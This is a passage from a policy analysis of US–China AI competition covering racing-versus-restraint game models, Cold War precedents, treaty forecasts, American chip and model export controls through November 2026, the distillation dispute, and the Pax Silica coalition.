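Anthropic's paper makes the fullest recent case for pursuing a lead. It argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to change the balance of power and to let authoritarian governments automate repression, so democracies should set its rules. Chinese laboratories have the talent to compete but too few chips, and the paper says they keep up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. It estimates that American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington closed those routes. The lead would then help sustain itself, because the best models help to build their successors and attract partners to the American side. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China would go best if the United States were ahead.

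Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it competes with the companies it wants to restrict, but its forecast is easy to check. In December 2026, Raschka measured a lag of about three months, far less than 12. That measurement excludes unreleased models and proprietary Chinese ones, which Anthropic says are now some laboratories' best.

Ding disputes that such a lead would matter much. He argues that general-purpose technologies have taken decades to change economies and armies, and that electricity transformed militaries mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic expects armed forces to field new capabilities within weeks. A 24-month lead would matter a great deal if adoption takes weeks, but very little if it takes ten years. There is already some evidence of fast adoption in software. Anthropic reports that with its Mythos model, the makers of Firefox fixed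 more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. But a browser is easier to change than an army, and Ding's historical examples are a good reason not to assume that adoption will be as fast outside software.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) grant that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would give a decisive advantage, and argue that this is a reason not to race for it. They are responding to writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects countries with superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". They reason that if he is right and China knows it, an American project would threaten China's survival, because it might disable the nuclear forces that deter an attack. China would then have good reason to sabotage or bomb the data centres before the work was finished.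 The United States could avoid this only if China failed to see the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. But the argument for racing assumes that states understand the stakes, a project of that size would be almost impossible to hide, and the United States would not have a decisive lead in a race that China could win.

This argument is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner but a weaker one to Anthropic, which describes a contest with no finish line. It still applies to Anthropic's hope that the lead will keep growing, because a rival has more to fear from waiting when the lead looks larger and more permanent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this logic with a fictional story. An American company with government help builds a system that can do almost all remote work, China threatens war, and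 Washington accepts an agreement under which China checks that American development is slowing down.

### When restraint pays: a two-player example

A simple game with illustrative numbers helps to show what these writers disagree about. Two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both show restraint, each scores 3. If one races alone, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both race, each scores 1. Whatever the other country does, racing scores one point more than restraint (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So both race and score 1, although both could have had 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

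If racing can cause an accident that harms everyone, each country's payoff falls by L whenever either of them races. L is the expected loss, the damage an accident would do multiplied by its probability.

| | L = 0 | L = 2 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| One races alone (racer's score first) | 4 and 0 | 2 and −2 | 0 and −4 |
| Both race | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 | −3 and −3 |

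Let p be the chance that the other country restrains. A country that restrains has an expected payoff of 3p − (1 − p)L. A country that races has an expected payoff of p(4 − L) + (1 − p)(1 − L), which simplifies to 3p + 1 − L. Restraint's payoff is higher by pL − 1, so restraint is the better choice when p is greater than 1/L. If L is 2, a country should restrain when it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so, and if L is 4, when it thinks this is more than 25% likely. If L is 1 or less, restraint is never the better choice.

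Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. In the example, a country that is certain its rival will race still gains a point by racing too, however large L becomes. So even if both countries fear accidents, each also needs some reason to believe that the other will hold back.

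*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view and treats the AI race as a true prisoner's dilemma. It argues that governments care about their strength relative to a rival's, and that defeat looks immediate while losing control of an AI system looks like a problem for later. In the example's terms, leaders act as if L were below 1. The dispute is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about whether leaders will believe the danger is real in time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how a modest risk can make careful play more rewarding. In its basic round, two players who both cut corners do better than two who are both careful. But over the whole race, careful play gives the higher expected total once constant corner-cutting carries more than about a 13% risk of losing everything.

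The example has only two players, but many companies and countries can cause an accident. If ten other developers each independently have a 90% chance of showing restraint, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%, which is too low when L is 2. The example also treats each country as a single decision-maker. But a company may collect the profits of racing while the public bears most of the loss, and a president may fear looking weak before an election more than an accident after it. Finally, the players choose once and know their exact positions, whereas real competitors keep adjusting and are unsure who is ahead.

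Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, address the last of these problems. In their model, two companies can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the leader gets ahead of safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. The companies race when the risk is low. When it is high, the only stable outcome is for the leader to slow down until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, either racing or restraint can be stable. Restraint is easier to sustain here than in the simple game because the danger depends on whoever is ahead, so a leader that pauses makes itself safer even if its rival keeps going. Secrecy weakens this result because a company that can hide its progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. Fudenberg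 and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates an AI race between two countries. The probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race at full speed, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, and 27% if both do. The leader can therefore get most of the benefit of a 12-month joint pause by pausing alone, but it would be overtaken if it paused for longer than a year. A joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country has come through its period of rapid AI progress. If the second country still has to go through its own, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79%. The results depend too heavily on this assumption to be used to estimate the real risk, but they show why a pause by the leading countries alone might achieve very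 little.

### How far the Cold War is a guide

The United States and the Soviet Union learned to restrain each other slowly, starting with better communication and only later limiting weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. That August they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but did not limit the number of weapons. They did not limit long-range missile launchers until 1972, after the Soviet arsenal had grown by thousands of warheads.

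This history supports the narrow bargain. After a frightening crisis, the rivals agreed on easy communication measures before harder limits, and they kept competing throughout. AI diplomacy has begun in a similar way. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest in talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. This time a demonstration, rather than a near-disaster, led to the agreement, which came about five months later. The hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

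The later steps may be harder to copy. The 1972 arms limits came when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so both sides could accept similar numbers. The United States is far ahead in AI computing power, so an equal cap would constrain it much more than China, while a freeze would lock China into second place. The 1963 test ban shows that some agreements are possible even when one side is ahead, but it did not require either side to give up weapons.

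AI is also harder to limit by agreement than nuclear missiles were. Governments owned every nuclear missile, while private companies develop the leading AI models, so a government would first have to impose any limit on its own industry. Satellites could photograph missile silos, but a trained model is a file that can be copied to a few disks. Nine years passed between the hotline and the missile limits, and an AI rule that took that long to negotiate would cover systems that were no longer in use.

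Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about detection. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from civilian AI and the wider economy, and inspection has worked before under those conditions. But the companies closest to building such a system sell AI to the public, and they need the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers. An inspector would have to distinguish between these two uses, so the outcome depends on verification methods still in development.

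### Forecasts of an agreement

The largest recent survey comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. More than 80% of respondents rated the expected coherence of AI governance in 2035 below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the median rating was 29. Most respondents therefore expect some form of fragmentation, although the scale does not distinguish two hostile blocs from a harmless patchwork of rules.

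More respondents named a US–Chinese agreement than any other route to binding multilateral rules. Brandt and Segal call this "a dim prospect" in their commentary *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*. Over 70% of the experts thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% thought it would have little effect, so they seem to expect something like the Cuban pattern. The council recruited them from its own members and a network of partner institutes, and 84% of those who gave a location lived in North America, so they do not represent world opinion. They also answered before the agreement of September 2026.

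Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) collects public forecasts of whether both countries will be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In October 2024 the forecast was 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 37% by 2040. It had hardly changed by July 2025, at 19%, 30% and 40%. In August, after the two action plans, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. With only 22 forecasters, a fall of that size could come from a few people changing their minds.

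Forecasts on a similar question were much higher. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asked whether the United States and China would *sign* such a treaty, and in January 2025 its 19 forecasters put the probability at 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035 and 71% by 2040. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because a country can sign a treaty years before it becomes a party to it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their 1974 treaty limiting nuclear tests. But the gap is too large for the wording alone to explain, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either set of forecasts.

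*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes efforts toward a treaty as at a very early stage and suggests beginning with a survey of American and Chinese experts on which risks they believe in. It also notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would favour slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A treaty before 2030 therefore looks unlikely. These forecasts have much less bearing on lower levels of coordination, since governments can exchange warnings or compare tests without a treaty.

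## Controls on chips, models and minerals

A treaty on AI may be many years away, but Washington and Beijing already bargain over the technology through trade. American companies design the best AI chips, and China processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. Since April 2025 each government has tightened its controls on these goods, loosened them in return for concessions, and tightened them again. As a result, by November 2026 hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington was willing to sell to China were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland.

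### How a chip control works

Under American law, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, to send China a chip above certain performance thresholds. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't get under the threshold by quoting the speed for a different bit length.

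Manufacturers can, however, design chips to stay within the export limits. Since October 2023 the main threshold has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area. Nvidia built the H20 for Chinese customers with a TPP of just under 2,400. It had much less processing power than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell in China, but its memory was faster. A model answering users' questions spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so the H20 ran models well even though it was poor at training them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now takes memory speed into account too.

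Exporters who need a licence may still get one, depending on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS turns down almost every application, while under "case-by-case review" it decides each one on its merits. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing any threshold for requiring a licence.

The controls also apply outside the United States and China. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, but the Foreign Direct Product Rule brings them under American law because TSMC uses American technology. BIS also looks at where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters, so it treats the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese. The controls had a large gap until November 2026, because a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent time on them in somebody else's data centre.

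### From the H20 to the Busan truce

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all, and Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it $5.5 billion. In July the administration promised to grant the licences as part of the deal for Chinese rare earths. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

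Beijing then urged Chinese firms to avoid the H20. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

That autumn both governments escalated. At the end of September BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by those companies. On 9 October China's Ministry of Commerce announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The ministry would review applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with military potential. The licence requirement closely resembled the Foreign Direct Product Rule, because China was claiming authority over foreign-made goods that contained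 only a small amount of Chinese material.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House published the terms on 1 November in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). China agreed to suspend the October controls worldwide and to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. It also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies and to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year. The United States suspended its new ownership rule for one year from 10 November 2025 and cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points.

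The general licences spare exporters from applying shipment by shipment, but the licensing system stays in place and Beijing can withdraw the licences. The White House therefore overstated what China gave up when it presented them as "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Most of the American concessions were also temporary.

Even so, the truce is reciprocal restraint, the fourth of the five levels of coordination. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, since a manufacturer that stops receiving gallium will complain to its government within weeks. But the truce limited only the trade weapons, not anything either country does with AI. Its terms do not mention sales of advanced AI chips to China.

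### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200, which has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026). The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

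An exporter has to certify several things:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders as a result, and the chips will not take up factory capacity needed for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer will screen its customers so that nobody under American restrictions can use the chips remotely.
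- An independent laboratory in the United States will confirm the chips' performance before they leave.

The last condition means that chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States for testing, and direct exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial. The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the country but are not meant for use there, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). The US government therefore collects a quarter of the declared value of every H200 that passes through on its way to China.

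In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) statement, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips and software will not build up a Chinese alternative, but this works only if China buys the chips.

### Why the licensed chips did not move

China showed little interest at first. When BIS posted the rule, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was already complaining that Beijing was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but none had received any. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but the number was "very few", according to *US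 official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

Beijing relented slightly that summer. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In September Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, wrote that Chinese customs was still blocking the H200s. This was true of most of them, but the headline's "no chips shipped" was wrong.

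The fullest account is AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from November. Two people familiar with the matter said about 600,000 H200 chips were stored in Hong Kong. Chinese officials had told companies in July that they could import limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and should use Chinese processors to run their models. This division makes sense for a government that wants to build up its own chip industry. Training a leading model is harder than running one, and Chinese chips are least adequate for it, while running models creates the large, steady demand that a young industry needs.

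Conflicting rules may explain why so many chips ended up in Hong Kong. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing wanted most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. But the January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Hong Kong satisfies both governments because American export law treats it as part of China, and it lies outside the mainland's customs border.

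The figure of 600,000 is still uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and earlier deliveries had been minimal. If those sales covered 600,000 chips, each would have cost about $4,000. The black-market prices in the same Reuters story imply that an H200 in a server cost more than $30,000 a year earlier. So either the stockpile is much smaller than the two sources said, or Nvidia had not yet booked most of it as sales. In either case, Beijing was admitting far fewer chips than Washington had licensed.

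### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, as Trump set out to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the administration extended its chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world to obtain a licence if they know the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

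A "large amount" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200 chips, far fewer than a developer would use to train a frontier model. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing across several sites, because BIS combines the TPP of data centres that are networked to work as one.

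Recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or a social media user sees next, are exempt. That spares much of the ordinary business of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, but it makes enforcement harder. The same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and the data centre's owner may not be able to tell which they are doing.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system. The five countries are not adversaries of the United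 States, but their governments now have to police Chinese customers on Washington's behalf or risk these penalties.

This partly reverses an earlier policy. The Biden administration's rules of January 2025 would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere, and the November rule formally abolished them. In July Kessler told Congress that they were not worth replacing, but four months later the Trump administration brought back part of the idea for five countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, which Kessler's office only issued.

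The rule may have been timed as a bargaining move, or it may have been a response to domestic pressure. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology just before meeting Xi. But the same story describes a Commerce Department under pressure at home, after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling and let Chinese firms train models abroad. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Domestic pressure better explains why the rule appeared at all, because a government that wanted only leverage could have threatened a regulation instead of issuing one that took effect three days later. The diplomatic calendar may still have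 influenced the choice of week.

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and promised countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that a deadline for the minerals deal was approaching. Trump and Xi nevertheless met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and both spoke warmly of relations. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they had already agreed to extend the trade truce until 10 January 2027. But they left the chip dispute unresolved.

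By then Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation products to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The arrangement Trump announced in December 2025 had produced one quarter of substantial sales.

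### When the controlled product is a model

Most of these controls concern hardware, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same powers against finished models. It made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June until 1 July. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argued in October that the government had in practice created a licensing system for AI models, although the executive order behind its testing framework called the framework voluntary.

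This posed a different risk to foreign customers than chip controls do. A data centre keeps the chips it has already bought if the US government bans further shipments, but a company that uses a closed model over the internet loses access as soon as the developer switches it off. In this case, an American decision made the models unavailable for 19 days.

The rules for models are also harder to predict than those for chips, where a buyer can look up the TPP threshold. The Biden-era rules created an export category for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but the administration never enforced it and abolished it in November. Allies can therefore no longer learn from the regulations which models Washington might restrict next.

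After June, an ally considering one of the American plan's export packages had a concrete reason to consider the risks of depending on it. It is too early to tell whether any government has changed its purchases as a result, and the quick return of the models will have limited the damage. But a cautious buyer can protect itself by keeping an open-weight model ready as a substitute, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

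### The dispute over copied models

Washington also accuses Chinese developers of copying technology they cannot buy through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation requires no stolen files and takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but Washington objects to distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

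In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones, according to Asia Times (2026).

Chinese state media treated the complaints as a sign of fear. Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, argued on 26 July that models from companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu now matched the leading American ones and that "the United States' panic makes sense". In its view, Washington no longer expected to defeat China and was trying to keep its lead as long as possible.

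This argument concerns American motives and doesn't settle whether copying took place. Both sides could be partly right. Asia Times describes two techniques that Chinese developers have used to save computing power, neither of which depends on copying. A "mixture of experts" activates only a small part of the model for each query, and "sparse attention" focuses computation on the most relevant parts of a text. These techniques reduce the cost of building and running a model, while distillation supplies good examples to train it on. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed.

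The extent to which Chinese models depend on distillation matters for the argument over chip controls. If they depend on it heavily, China needs continued access to American models as well as American chips, and making its own chips would not end its dependence. But that access is difficult to cut off, because an American company that sells answers to millions of customers cannot be sure that none of them is saving the answers for a competitor.

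### Leverage or self-sufficiency

Supporters of using the controls as leverage argue that China needs chips it cannot make, so Washington can trade access for concessions. Critics reply that each restriction gives China another reason to build its own chip industry, and that once it has done so it will no longer need to make a deal.

Chinese companies still appear to want American chips. Reuters found in November that Nvidia's H200 had capabilities Chinese alternatives could not yet match. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was selling on the unofficial market for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia graphics cards, which American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

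China's limited chip production helps explain this demand. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 of them that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its output for 2025. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, more than Kessler's maximum, and Huawei may not meet its plan for 2026. But if the plan and the Hong Kong stockpile are both as large as reported, Beijing was keeping out as many chips as Huawei hoped to make in a year, and the stockpiled H200 is more powerful than the 910C.

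The Chinese government accepted a shortage and forced its companies to pay triple prices to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington controls, which is the strongest evidence against the leverage argument. An offer of H200s is therefore worth a great deal to Alibaba but much less to the officials who negotiate with the United States.

It is harder to show that the controls caused this attitude. China was already seeking self-sufficiency in chips in 2015 through its *Made in China 2025* programme, seven years before the main American controls. If restrictions drove the policy, loosening them should have weakened it, yet Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and the H200 just after Washington allowed them. A critic of the controls could reply that the loosening came too late, because Chinese planners could no longer count on American supply after the H20 had gone from legal to restricted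 and back within a few months. Both explanations fit the facts and imply that selling more chips now will not change Beijing's mind.

The record of bargains is also mixed. The United States regained access to rare earths twice, in mid-2025 and at Busan, each time by giving up a restriction of its own. But China's control of minerals has also limited American policy. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks, to avoid tension with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" and said the department had not added a Chinese company to the blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

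So far this bargaining has produced no agreement on the dangers of AI. The American trade representative said chip controls did not come up when the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, expected the September talks to yield only "toothless" clauses on risk because Washington would not compromise on technology. Keeping chip controls separate from the safety talks let the talks continue after the new chip rule in November, but it also means the controls give China no reason to accept limits on its models.

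The controls have not kept Chinese models out of other countries either. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, and American companies for just under 16%. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one company's automated system can download the same model thousands of times while another company downloads it once and serves millions of people. But the result is plausible, because a Chinese developer that is short of chips cannot easily serve the whole world from its own data centres. It can instead give its model away and let customers supply the hardware, much of it made by Nvidia.

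Chipmaking equipment may give Washington more to bargain with than chips do. The Dutch company ASML has been unable to sell its most advanced chip-printing machines to China since 2019, and sales of its better older machines have been restricted since 2023. Beijing turns away finished chips because they would delay self-sufficiency, but it would welcome machines that sped it up. An American government is unlikely to offer such machines because they would help China make its own chips.

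## Two rival coalitions: Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Export controls are less effective if allies sell what American companies may not, and a country can't stop buying Chinese minerals until others produce enough of them. The United States needs partners to solve both problems, and since December 2025 it has recruited them into Pax Silica, a State Department initiative. China has recruited members for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries agreed to found it a year later. Pax Silica is about who mines, makes and ships the physical inputs to AI, while WAICO is meant to help poorer countries use AI. A government might reasonably want both, and at least one has joined both.

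### How Pax Silica grew

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The declaration covers critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. The members want to depend less on vulnerable supply chains, which largely means depending less on China, since it refines most of the critical minerals.

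The Pax Silica declaration creates no legal duties. The *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), issued by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information two days after the signing, called it "non-binding". Pax Silica also has no treaty, secretariat or voting procedure, so a majority cannot overrule a member and members cannot enforce each other's commitments. The State Department convenes the meetings, and Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, leads the effort.

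Those easy terms helped Pax Silica grow. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February, followed by Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), ten more countries signed in the week of the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June. That brought the number to 24. The European Commission also signed for the European Union, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). At the end of July, Italy became the 25th country to sign.

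The State Department always described Pax Silica as concerned with AI more than chips, and the list of members supports that description. It includes Argentina and Chile, which have lithium, and Paraguay, which has spare hydroelectric power. A group focused on chips would have little use for them. The coalition's purpose was unclear at first, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Indian media presented it as a grouping of the big semiconductor producers, while others saw a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

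The Netherlands and Taiwan, the two places a chip coalition would need most, have not fully joined Pax Silica. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, took part from the start but did not sign, and Dutch officials and companies worried in June 2026 that the coalition would bring further limits on sales to China. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the leading chips, is an observer. This is not a great weakness in practice, because both already apply their own export controls and neither is moving closer to Beijing. But it does show that Washington's most valuable arrangements still depend on bilateral pressure and American export law, and would do so even if Pax Silica did not exist.

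### From a broad statement to a narrower declaration

At the June summit, the State Department also published a separate statement on AI opportunity, which 35 countries signed. At least ten of them must have signed without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the signatories favour AI regulation that encourages innovation and plan joint research on energy infrastructure and critical minerals. They would also let venture capital move more freely between their countries and expand access to computing power. They agreed only to "explore" exporting AI technology packages together.

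MLex summarises the statement as a preference for pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This is the position of the American action plan, which other governments have now endorsed by signing the statement. The statement's effect on actual rules is doubtful. The European Union signed the main Pax Silica declaration but kept its AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws anywhere, and the declaration could not have required otherwise because it is non-binding.

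On 15 November 2026, a smaller group of ten countries went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at what the State Department called a founders' retreat. The signatories were the original seven plus Qatar, the Emirates and India, the first ten countries to join Pax Silica. None was a member of the European Union.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text. It creates a common framework for identifying two kinds of asset that the ten would protect:

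- **Sensitive technologies:** goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capabilities that would give a hostile buyer or thief a military, intelligence or economic advantage.
- **Critical infrastructure:** ports, transport and energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them, where hostile control or a leak of data could do serious harm.

The ten also called for stronger enforcement of their national policies on both. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. (The text refers throughout to "super intelligence", which has been the Trump administration's name for AI in general since September 2026.)

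If the ten draw up and apply a single list of sensitive technologies, they will have a common standard, the third of the five levels of coordination. Enforcing it would mean turning away some buyers, which is the fourth level. By early December they had agreed on the categories and proposed the groups. The agreements fit Cihon and colleagues' trade-off between breadth and depth: 35 countries would sign a statement about opportunity, 25 a declaration about supply chains, and ten a text about protecting technology from hostile states.

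### Money, a shipping pilot and a disputed zone

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and hoped private and sovereign investors would add more. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that covers the American civil service, could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had provided or the department had spent. Even the full sum would be modest compared with Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China, which brought in almost ten times as much in the quarter that ended in October.

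The most specific project is a shipping pilot in Panama called the Silicon Highway. Shippers would register their cargo with a cryptographic record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Software would then compare the record with cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping data to estimate the risk that something is wrong. Low-risk cargo from trusted shippers would move through quickly, so customs officers could spend their time on the rest. The system could catch smuggled chips, for example when the declared goods don't match the shipping history. It would also give whoever decides which shippers to trust some power over trade, though national customs law would still govern the final decision.

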